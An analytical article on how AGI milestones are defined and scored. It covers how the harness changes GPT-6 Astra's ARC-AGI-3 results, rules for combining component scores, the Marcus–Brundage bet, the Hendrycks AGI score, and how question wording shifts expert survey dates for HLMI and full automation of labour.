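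The drawback is that other people can't repeat the test. In 2025 critics accused Meta of publishing results for Llama 4 from an internal build instead of the public one, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW also reports that OpenAI revised a score for its GPT-5.6 Sol on a hacking benchmark from 5.5% to 11.5%, and that the higher figure came from a reasoning level the company doesn't sell. Even the word "released" has to be defined, because OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, to a limited set of organisations first and planned to open it to subscribers over the following days.

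### One model, two scores

Astra launched in September 2026 with two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games on a coloured grid. The player isn't told the rules, the goal or what the controls do, but people can solve all the games. A model earns points for each level it completes, and the points depend on the human baseline number of actions divided by the model's own, squared. A model that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 therefore gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more. The total is a compensatory score because it is an average over all the games.

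A harness is the software around a model. It controls what input the model receives, which tools it can use and what information carries over from one request to the next. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that *ARC-AGI-3* leaves many of these choices open, such as whether to show the grid as an image, as symbols or as a list of what changed. Memory matters most for Astra's two scores. A language model keeps nothing between requests, so the harness has to resend any earlier information the model needs.

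ARC Prize's Standard harness sends the record of the game and the model's visible replies back to the model. It discards the private reasoning the model produces before each reply, and it drops the oldest turns once the history passes 175,000 characters, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Provider Adapter harness instead uses the provider's own memory features. For Astra, it preserves the private reasoning and replaces old turns with a summary (compaction). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on 55 of the private games and the cost of each run, rounded here to the nearest thousand dollars.

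| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two scores people quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels and harnesses. The gap between harnesses is 36 points when both run at "max" effort and 45 when both run at "high". The Adapter runs were also cheaper at every effort level.

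In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be chance, since ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. The harness could also explain it, because a model that can't reason privately has to work through the problem in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

To find out which change matters most, Lencevicius ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the public games. The model averaged 9 points out of 100 in the Standard harness, and 63 when summaries replaced the dropped turns. The Standard harness also includes an invitation for the model to repeat in each reply anything it may need later. When Lencevicius removed that invitation, the average fell to 36. Sending back the private reasoning, still without the invitation, raised it to 72. Most of the gap in these games therefore closed without access to private reasoning.

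The evidence is limited because Lencevicius counted one run per game and setting, and chose games where the published gap was large. Two runs of the same game in the Standard harness scored 58 and 18.

A separate experiment with a small OpenAI model shows more clearly why memory matters. When a harness dropped a fact that the model could look up again, the model answered correctly in all 200 episodes. When the model could not look the fact up, it answered correctly in 15 of 200, about as often as by guessing. A model also cannot look up a rule that it worked out on an early level of a game, because the game never displays the rule.

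### Which score should count

ARC Prize reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness tests all models through the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The Adapter measures how well a model performs with the memory features its provider designed for it. OpenAI prefers this kind of test because ChatGPT works the same way. The Adapter arguably also allows a fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move.

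But the Adapter makes it harder to compare companies, because each company has its own features. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, called this "a potential parity issue" but accepted it as long as the settings and cost are clear. Readers can still easily miss the difference between harnesses. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

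Suppose a milestone requires a score of 90% on ARC-AGI-3 but doesn't name a harness. Astra met that component on its launch day under one reading, but no system had met it under the other. Specifying the official leaderboard would not have resolved the ambiguity. In March 2026, the paper *ARC-AGI-3* said official scores would use no harness beyond a short common prompt, but by September ARC Prize was reporting results from two harnesses.

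Neither of ARC Prize's harnesses is built around strategies for the games. A harness built around such strategies can supply some of the intelligence that the test should measure. With one such harness, which researchers made by hand, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The software project Strands Agents claims that its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%, though this is a vendor's figure for its own product.

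### Budget, attempts and help

A budget can limit money, time or moves. ARC Prize stops a model on a level once it has used five times as many actions as the median human. Its testing policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but all 12 Astra runs in the table cost more than that, so a forecaster who relied on the written cap would have ruled out the result that made the news.

Which system looks better can depend on whether it has to solve a task once or on every attempt. On Toolathlon, Anthropic gave each model three tries at every task. Fable 5.1 solved 81.5% of the tasks at least once and 73.1% all three times. The older Opus 4.8, which Anthropic ran without safeguards, solved more tasks at least once (88.0%) but slightly fewer all three times (71.3%).

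Allowing retries has a larger effect when a milestone has several components. Suppose a system passes each of four tests 80% of the time and its failures are unrelated. It has a 41% chance of passing all four with one try at each, and a 97% chance with three. A milestone that requires passing several tests is therefore much easier than its pass marks suggest if it doesn't limit retries.

Tools are the most obvious kind of help. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a route finder and then a program to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and points out that its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. By default it gives models no tools, but it can't be certain they have none, because a provider may run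 tools on its own servers, where nobody outside the company can see them.

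## All, most or an average: rules for combining the components

A tester who has settled what counts as one system still needs a rule for turning its separate results into a single verdict. Suppose a milestone has n components. Write xi for the system's score on component i, from 0 to 1, and ci for that component's pass mark. The three usual rules are:

All: xi ≥ ci for every component i

At least k of n: the number of components with xi ≥ ci is k or more

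Weighted average: w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wnxn ≥ T, where the weights w add up to 1 and T is the threshold

The first rule defines a conjunctive milestone and is the same as the second rule with k set to n. The third rule gives a compensatory score unless T is 1. In that case the system needs full marks on every component, so strength in one can't make up for weakness in another.

The next table illustrates the rules with invented scores on ten components. The pass mark is 70%, k is 8, and the equally weighted average must reach 80%.

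| Illustration | Scores | All ten | At least eight | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 75% on all ten | Pass | Pass | Fail (75%) |
| System B | 100% on nine, 0% on one | Fail | Pass | Pass (90%) |
| System C | 100% on five, 65% on five | Fail | Fail | Pass (82.5%) |
| System D | 70% on eight, 0% on two | Fail | Pass | Fail (56%) |

A system that passes all ten components always passes at least eight. The average rule is not consistently easier or harder than the other two, because System A passes both of them but fails the average, and System C does the opposite.

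The rule would also affect what a developer aiming at the milestone works on. If every component must pass, only work on the failing components helps. If eight of ten are enough, the developer can give up on the worst two and concentrate on the components just below the pass mark. If the components are averaged, the developer should work wherever points are easiest to gain, which may be on something the system already does well.

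### How much the rule changes the odds

Suppose, as an illustration, that each of ten components has an 80% chance of passing and that they are independent, meaning that the result on one gives no information about the others. For n such components with probability p each:

P(all n) = p^n

P(at least k) = the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n components pass. For example, there are 45 ways to choose eight out of ten. The chance of exactly eight passes is 30.20%, of exactly nine 26.84%, and of all ten 10.74%, so the chance of at least eight is 67.8%.

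| Chance of each component (illustration) | All ten | At least eight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5.5% |
| 80% | 10.7% | 67.8% |
| 90% | 34.9% | 93.0% |
| 95% | 59.9% | 98.8% |

The average rule requires a score for each component, not just a pass or fail. Suppose the ten scores are independent, each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 60% and 100%, and the pass mark is 68%. Each component then has an 80% chance of passing, as before. The chance that the average reaches 68% is over 99.9%, because a few low scores hardly ever outweigh the rest. Raising the average threshold to 80% would reduce the chance to 50%. Real components are rarely independent. If the ten scores always moved together, all three rules would give an 80% chance at a mark of 68%.

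The last row of the table can also describe faulty tests. If a system has all ten abilities but each test wrongly fails it 5% of the time, it has only a 60% chance of passing all ten tests. Allowing two failures raises that chance to almost 99%, but then a system that lacks two of the abilities can also pass.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet: eight of ten

In December 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI, made a public bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. Under the terms set out in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI systems can perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The first four are tasks that Marcus and Brundage would expect of ordinary adults, the next two are at the level of human experts, and the last four are at the limits of the most able people.

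| Level | Task |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it accurately without spoilers |
| Ordinary adult | Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text |
| Ordinary adult | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts |
| Ordinary adult | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it |
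| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases |
| Expert | Produce over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by working with a non-expert |
| Limit of human ability | Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no help |
| Limit of human ability | Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar with little or no help |
| Limit of human ability | Make Nobel-level scientific discoveries with little or no help |
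| Limit of human ability | Translate published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Even if AI can do the first six tasks, it must also do at least two of the last four for Brundage to win. Each task counts equally in the bet, although some overlap. A system that understands a film will probably understand a novel, and one that writes a great screenplay may also write a great book. Rules that count passes give extra weight to any ability that more than one task requires.

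Several tasks themselves have parts that must all succeed. The book task requires both fiction and non-fiction. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task in a discussion with Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who first framed it. Marcus and Brundage then narrowed the task to proofs that rely only on material already in computer-checkable libraries, or material that can be traced back to them with limited extra reading. To succeed, a system would have to translate all 20 of 20 papers. If it had a 95% chance on each paper and its failures were unrelated, it would translate all 20 only 36% of the time. The judges also have final discretion over this task.

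Marcus and Brundage agreed to choose the panel of judges together. The judges may consult anyone and take months to decide whether each task was feasible by the deadline at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can count as feasible even if nobody has built a system for it, so the bet avoids the problem that the old Atari game causes for Metaculus. But the judges will have to estimate what somebody could have built, which is easier to dispute than a demonstration.

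The same-system clause is loose. It rules out ten completely separate systems but lets developers adapt a system to a task at reasonable cost. Marcus and Brundage justify this by noting that nobody expects a person to write a great screenplay without ever having seen a film. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the result wouldn't depend on advances in hardware.

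### What the odds say about Brundage and Marcus

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. At these 10:1 odds, Brundage breaks even on average only if his chance of winning is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. If he thought the tasks were independent and equally likely, he would need to give each about an 89% chance of being achieved, including the prize-winning books and the scientific discoveries.

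Both men promised to donate their own amounts whatever happens, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. Marcus and Brundage added that the odds reflected Brundage's strong confidence, and asked readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them. The odds don't show how likely Marcus thought he was to win, because anyone who put Brundage's chance below 91% would expect to gain on average from taking Marcus's side of the bet.

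Brundage expected very rapid AI progress by default, but he was unsure that this was ideal and thought there should be "brakes". He and Marcus agreed that an AI completing eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

In a copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* stored in January 2025, 54 other forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance and Brundage 17%. The same page showed a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030, and a 90% chance that it could translate arbitrary proofs by then. These forecasts are consistent with the odds on the bet because they allow two more years and cover two of the likelier tasks, while Brundage needs six others as well to win.

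According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus made a stricter kind of forecast for the first year, that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. The bet allows some variation between systems, so even a correct forecast of this kind would not show exactly how many tasks the judges would have accepted.

### Marcus's ten points in September 2026

On 6 September 2026, three days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived. Marcus objected that Huang had given no evidence or definition. Business Today reported that Marcus had shared a "10-point definition of AGI" and found that Astra met only one or two of the points.

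The ten points are the tasks of the bet. Diario TI's Spanish-language report *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* says Marcus drew up the list with Brundage. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) says Marcus referred directly to the bet's criteria in his reply to Huang. Calling the list a "definition" is misleading because Marcus and Brundage had called eight successes strong evidence of generality, and had not claimed that a system must do all ten to be an AGI.

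In an undated first reaction to Astra, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. Users of Physics Forums copied that reaction into *On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion gleem started. Marcus called it very tentative, so his later, higher count may simply reflect a closer look.

The video game and proof tasks seem the most likely candidates for his "one or two". Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games, although small grid puzzles are very different from almost any video game. It has also done the kind of work that the proof task requires. AGI Society reports OpenAI's claim that Astra formalised and verified a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proposed proof, and outside mathematicians still had to examine it.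 Even if the proof is correct, it is only one, and the task requires 20 out of 20 from different areas.

If Marcus's count of one or two tasks was right in September 2026, Brundage would need six or seven more within 16 months. However, Marcus was counting what Astra could do, and the judges will consider whether any AI system could have done each task with some adaptation. Marcus is also a party to the bet. His count is informed, but a panel might have ruled differently on that date, and Brundage doesn't have to accept it.

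### Ten domains and one average

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose 33 authors include Marcus, proposed the percentage score that the RAND review describes. Under its definition, an AGI must have mental abilities at least as broad as a well-educated adult's and be at least as skilled in them. To make this definition checkable, the paper draws on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of data on human test scores. The theory groups tests by the broad abilities that appear to lie behind them.

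Each of ten domains counts for 10% of the score. The table below shows how many of those ten percentage points a model earned in each domain.

| Domain | Examples of what a tester checks | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, clear composition, English usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
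| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, planning, working out an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating a sequence; questions on a long video | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling stories, events or a user's corrections later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas fluently; not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising, producing and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
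| Auditory processing | Speech, natural conversation, rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, reacting, moving a pointer | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Most domains are divided into smaller abilities that each carry a share of the points, such as the five parts of general knowledge, worth 2% each. Sample questions include what happens if a person drops a glass bottle on concrete and what shape a particular molecule has. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the tasks but don't supply a fixed set of questions, and anyone can assess a model by hand. This makes the score harder to train for than a public exam, but two careful assessors may arrive at different totals. GPT-5's score of 57% dates from 2025 and is a poor guide to current systems, because the model has since had several successors.

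The three rules can lead to different conclusions from the same data. If the pass mark is 70% of a domain's points, a figure chosen here only for illustration, GPT-4 passes one domain and GPT-5 passes four. The average score rises from 27% for GPT-4 to 57% for GPT-5, but both models fail under the "all" rule.

The average registers gradual progress better than the other two rules, but it is a poor basis for forecasting a date. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points higher. A straight line through those two totals would reach 100% in early 2029. But memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve between the two models, so straight lines for those three domains would never reach 100%. Two data points are too few for either forecast, but they do show how an average can hide a component that isn't improving.

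### A total of 90% with no memory

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a high total score can hide a serious weakness. A model could score 90% with full marks in nine domains and zero for long-term memory storage. They compare such a model to a person with amnesia, because it would be severely limited despite its high total, and they recommend publishing the score for each domain alongside the total.

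"A Definition of AGI" uses the term "capability contortions" for cases where a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model that can't store new memories may instead keep a very long record of the conversation in its input. This works for some tasks, but the model has to process the record again each time and learns nothing lasting. A test that counts the record as memory would make the model's capability profile look more even than it is.

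Averaging scores is less risky for people than for AI systems, because human abilities tend to be correlated. A person who does very well in nine of these domains will rarely score zero in the tenth. AI developers can build systems with far more uneven abilities. The tests may therefore be sound, but adding up their scores, a practice that comes from testing people, may work badly for AI.

The weights are debatable too. Equal weights favour breadth, as Hendrycks and colleagues intend, but they also count a point for reaction speed the same as a point for reasoning. If memory storage had a weight of 20% and the other nine domains shared the remaining 80%, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to about 51%. Measurement can't settle which total is right, because the choice of weights depends on what people think matters.

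High scores on some components can't compensate for low scores on others under the formal definition, because only 100% counts as AGI. At that threshold the average becomes an "all" rule, so a zero in memory rules a system out. Compensation becomes a problem when people take a score of 57% to mean that a model is more than halfway to AGI, or when a forecasting question sets a lower threshold, such as 90%.

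### Did Marcus move the goalposts?

In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester accuses Marcus of changing standards. Forrester argues that he helped write the AGI score but answered Huang with the bet's list, and that several items on that list look more like superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond that of people.

The bet is ten months older than the score, which counts against part of this charge. Marcus went back to an earlier standard rather than inventing a harder one after seeing Astra. Forrester is right that the two standards are far apart. A score of 100% on the AGI score is set at the level of a well-educated adult, but almost no such adult could write a prize-winning novel or screenplay or make a Nobel-level discovery, and few could formalise mathematical proofs. Someone who managed the first six tasks would still lose the bet. One participant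 in the Physics Forums discussion doubted that most people would manage even the first four as easily as Marcus expects.

So failing the bet's test can show that a system lacks abilities that a few exceptional people have, but not that it is below human level.

Forrester's own verdict also depends on a combination rule. It defines AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building software tools. It calls Astra AGI even though it judges that Astra barely meets two of those three criteria and is weak on collaboration. Read literally, the definition joins the three with "and", so two should not be enough. Forrester avoids this problem by placing Astra at the first of four stages, "competent" AGI, for which unreliable collaboration is sufficient. There is little dispute about the facts of Astra, and most of the disagreement is about how many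 of the criteria a system has to meet and how well.

### Penalising uneven profiles

There are rules between "all" and the average. One family uses the generalised mean, which has an adjustable exponent p:

Mp = ((x1^p + x2^p + … + xn^p) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give more influence to the weakest scores. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, and requiring that score to reach a pass mark is the same as the "all" rule.

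For the domain scores in the table, p = 1/2 gives 49% for GPT-5 and 15% for GPT-4, compared with ordinary averages of 57% and 27%. GPT-4's score drops more because four of its domain scores are zero. The geometric mean is 0% for both models, since a single zero makes the product zero, so it doesn't show any of GPT-5's progress.

Fares Fourati, in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), objected that Hendrycks and colleagues' average lets exceptional ability in some domains offset failure in others. He proposed calculating the generalised mean for a range of exponents, from the ordinary average through the geometric mean to stricter versions, and averaging the results. This gives GPT-5 about 24%. A system can score highly only if it does well under the stricter means as well as the ordinary average.

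Strict means, such as the geometric mean, are too sensitive to scores near zero. If a hypothetical system scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth, its geometric mean is 0%. Raising the tenth score to 1% lifts the mean to 63%, although the system is hardly more capable. An assessor's decision about one small mark could therefore determine the result. Averaging over many exponents reduces the jump, but few readers could calculate or interpret the resulting number.

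### Levels of AGI

As AGI Society notes, Google DeepMind's 2023 framework "Levels of AGI" separates how broad a system's abilities are from how well it performs, instead of combining them into a single total. Its five performance levels are emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, and an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. The framework applies these levels separately to narrow and general systems, so a chess program can be superhuman without being an AGI.

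For a general system, the framework requires the stated performance on most cognitive tasks. This is a k-of-n rule that doesn't specify the tasks or the value of k. It allows for uneven ability, so a competent AGI may be superhuman at some tasks and weak at others. But nobody can use it to assign a level to a model like GPT-5, which gets full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, without first deciding which tasks to count.

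## Milestones defined by whole jobs, and what expert surveys say

Some milestones cover all human work without listing their components. AI Impacts, a research group, has used two such milestones in its surveys of AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports the 2023 survey, defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

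The word "every" in the definition of HLMI makes it a conjunctive milestone with thousands of components. O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of work, describes about 900 occupations and 19,000 tasks, and many of those tasks could be divided further. For each task, HLMI requires a machine to work without help, do better than human workers and cost less. A machine that drafted contracts better than any lawyer but cost twice as much would not meet the requirement for that task.

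The second milestone is the full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines could do it "better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL has fewer components than HLMI, but each is larger because a job contains many tasks. Under both definitions, respondents should ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as acceptance as a jury member. Both also include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so whether employers would use the machines doesn't matter.

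### Most, nearly all and every

Suppose, as an illustration, that the dates on which machines can first do each task follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 2035, with a standard deviation of 8 years. Machines can then do a share q of all tasks by

year(q) = 2035 + 8 × z(q)

Here z(q) is the number of standard deviations above the centre below which a share q of the curve lies. It is 0 for half the tasks, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. "Every" refers to the date of the last task. If n tasks have independent dates, the last one has an even chance of falling before the year for which q = 0.5^(1/n).

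| Wording (illustration) | Share of tasks | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Most | 50% | 2035 |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 2045 |
| Nearly all | 99% | 2054 |
| Every one of 1,000 tasks | 100% | 2061 |
| Every one of 19,000 tasks | 100% | 2067 |

Two people could agree completely about how the technology will develop and still give dates 32 years apart, because one meant "most" and the other meant "every". The last two rows also show that the date for "every" depends on how finely someone divides the work. This effect would be smaller for real tasks, because they are related to one another, and a milestone that requires 90% of tasks largely avoids it.

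Researchers seem to expect a longer wait for the last few tasks than the bell curve implies. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of people at three AI conferences about the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median answer was that machines could already do 21.5% of these tasks and would be able to do 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Respondents gave an even chance of reaching 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50, so they expected going from 90% to 99% to take as long as reaching 90% from the time of the survey. A bell curve that passed 50% after seven or eight years and 90% after 25 would reach 99% after about 39 years. The comparison is rough because some answers were shares for a given date and others were dates for a given share.

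More recent surveys with looser definitions give much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes a survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. On that definition, 22.3% of the researchers thought AGI already existed, and another 43.7% expected it within five years. The sample is small, but hardly anyone could say AGI already exists if the definition required machines to do every task better than people.

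*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, set the threshold at 80% of the respondent's own current work. Over half of Anthropic's staff expected that AI could do that by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers. Yet 39% of US adults expected that AI could make a Nobel-level discovery by then. Many people apparently find it easier to imagine AI making one brilliant discovery than doing most of an ordinary job, perhaps because they know how many different things their own job involves.

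The quality of work a milestone requires also matters. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from O\*NET. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, models succeeded about 60% of the time in mid-2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

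That sounds close to HLMI, but success here means work of "minimally sufficient quality", not work that is better than a person's. It also leaves out everything that isn't text. Even for office jobs, a model with a high success rate on single tasks can have a low one on the whole job. If a job consisted of 20 such tasks and failures were unrelated, a model would complete all 20 only 8% of the time at the lower rate and 54% at the higher one.

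### The same researchers, two questions

Comparing surveys can't isolate the effect of wording, because different people answer them. In Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013, HLMI meant a machine that could carry out *most* human professions as well as a typical human, and the median date was 2040. AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, used "every task" in its definition and got 2061. But *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI. People at such a conference might well expect HLMI early.

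Random assignment solves this problem, and AI Impacts used it for HLMI and FAOL. In October 2023, Grace's team invited everyone it could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues the year before. Of those contacted, 2,778 people (15%) responded. The survey software randomly gave some respondents the HLMI question and others the FAOL question. The analysis used 1,714 answers for HLMI and 774 for FAOL.

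Each person gave three points on a curve, such as the years by which the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL. The 10% dates were already a decade apart, at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

The 69-year gap runs in the wrong direction. If a job is made up of tasks, then machines that do every task better and more cheaply can also do every job better and more cheaply. For any date t:

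P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI. Respondents did not necessarily contradict themselves, because none of them dated both milestones. But with random assignment and groups this large, it is very unlikely that the gap arose because one group contained more sceptics. Something about the questions produced the gap, which has appeared in every round of the survey.

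| Survey fielded | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the first FAOL figure, 122 years after the survey, and calls the two questions logically similar.

### What could explain 69 years

Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts." They call it a framing effect to the extent that the two definitions describe the same event, but they list several differences between the questions.

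Only respondents asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so those asked about FAOL could allow for wars and other disasters. That would make their dates later, but hardly by 69 years unless they thought a long collapse of science was fairly likely.

The FAOL respondents also did more thinking before they answered. They first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and finally estimated a date for the automation of all occupations. Psychologists have found that spelling out the parts of an event can change how likely people think it is.

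This explanation fits a conjunctive milestone well, because the slowest component determines the date. The FAOL respondents had just been trying to identify that component, so their answer may be the more careful one. The date they gave may also be too late, if one vivid example of a difficult job made the whole milestone seem more remote than it is.

The respondents' own examples count against another possible explanation, that "occupation" makes people think of physical work while "task" makes them think of work at a computer. The kinds of occupation they most often named as likely to be among the last were computer and mathematical work (91 answers), science (77) and healthcare (56), followed by management and the arts. Of the top three, only healthcare involves a lot of physical work.

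Respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and forecast when employers would actually stop hiring people. If so, Sarma and colleagues' explanation, economic deployment, would correctly describe how people read the question. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly suggests in *AI Impacts Survey* that people may expect society to bar AI from at least one job, or expect some person somewhere to keep working. When a milestone is defined with a word like "all", a single protected job is enough to prevent it.

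The published results can't separate these explanations because the two groups' questions differed in several ways at once. A better experiment would change one thing at a time, for example by asking some HLMI respondents to name the hardest task first. If their date moved towards 2116, this preparation would be the main cause.

The same survey also asked about 39 single tasks. Respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2050. HLMI requires machines to be better than people at every task, including mathematics, so it can't come before 2050 if that date is right. Yet those asked about HLMI gave it an even chance of arriving by 2047. The discrepancy is small, and each single task had only about 250 answers, but it suggests that many people who answered the HLMI question weren't thinking of the hardest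 tasks it includes.

OpenAI proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, within three years of the survey. If the proof holds up, the researchers' date for mathematics, which looked like one of the hardest components, will have been more than two decades too late.

Even the form of the answer made a large difference. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied years, and the other half did the reverse. The first group's answers implied that HLMI was 17 years away, and the second group's implied 34. Grace and colleagues weight both forms equally in their 2047 figure, but they report HLMI and FAOL separately.

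A later reanalysis on AI Impacts' website, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combines the task and occupation answers into one estimate. It argues that the lack of a single headline estimate allows selective reading, and finds that people have quoted the HLMI dates far more often than the FAOL dates. Combining the answers is reasonable if both questions measure the same belief with different errors. But if the FAOL respondents were forecasting adoption, the combined date mixes forecasts of two different events and is not an estimate of either.

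### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts published its fourth survey round in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, the date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved five years earlier, to 2042, and the date for FAOL moved 18 years earlier, to 2098. Researchers thought HLMI was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024.

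The gap between the milestones has narrowed to 56 years, but the survey report still doesn't fully explain its size. It suggests that differences in definitions and questions may account for part of it. The meaning of the new figures depends on the explanation. If FAOL measures adoption, researchers now expect employers to take 56 years to fully adopt the technology. If it measures the same event as HLMI, the 2042 date is much less firm than it looks.

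The sample has weaknesses that probably affect both dates. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because the team drew its list from venues where those companies publish less and less. The responses also predate GPT-5 and the models that followed it. The 2042 date describes opinion at the end of 2024, though it was made public almost two years later.

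### The LEAP panel's definition of AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasting, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel's members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The institute also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026 it asked all three groups about AGI, using a definition that the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets out in detail.

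| Condition | HLMI | AGI in LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | All human work | Every primarily non-physical occupation |
| Share of tasks | Every task | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation |
| Human standard | Better than human workers | Better than a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance |
| Cost | Lower than human workers' | At most five times that of equivalent human labour |
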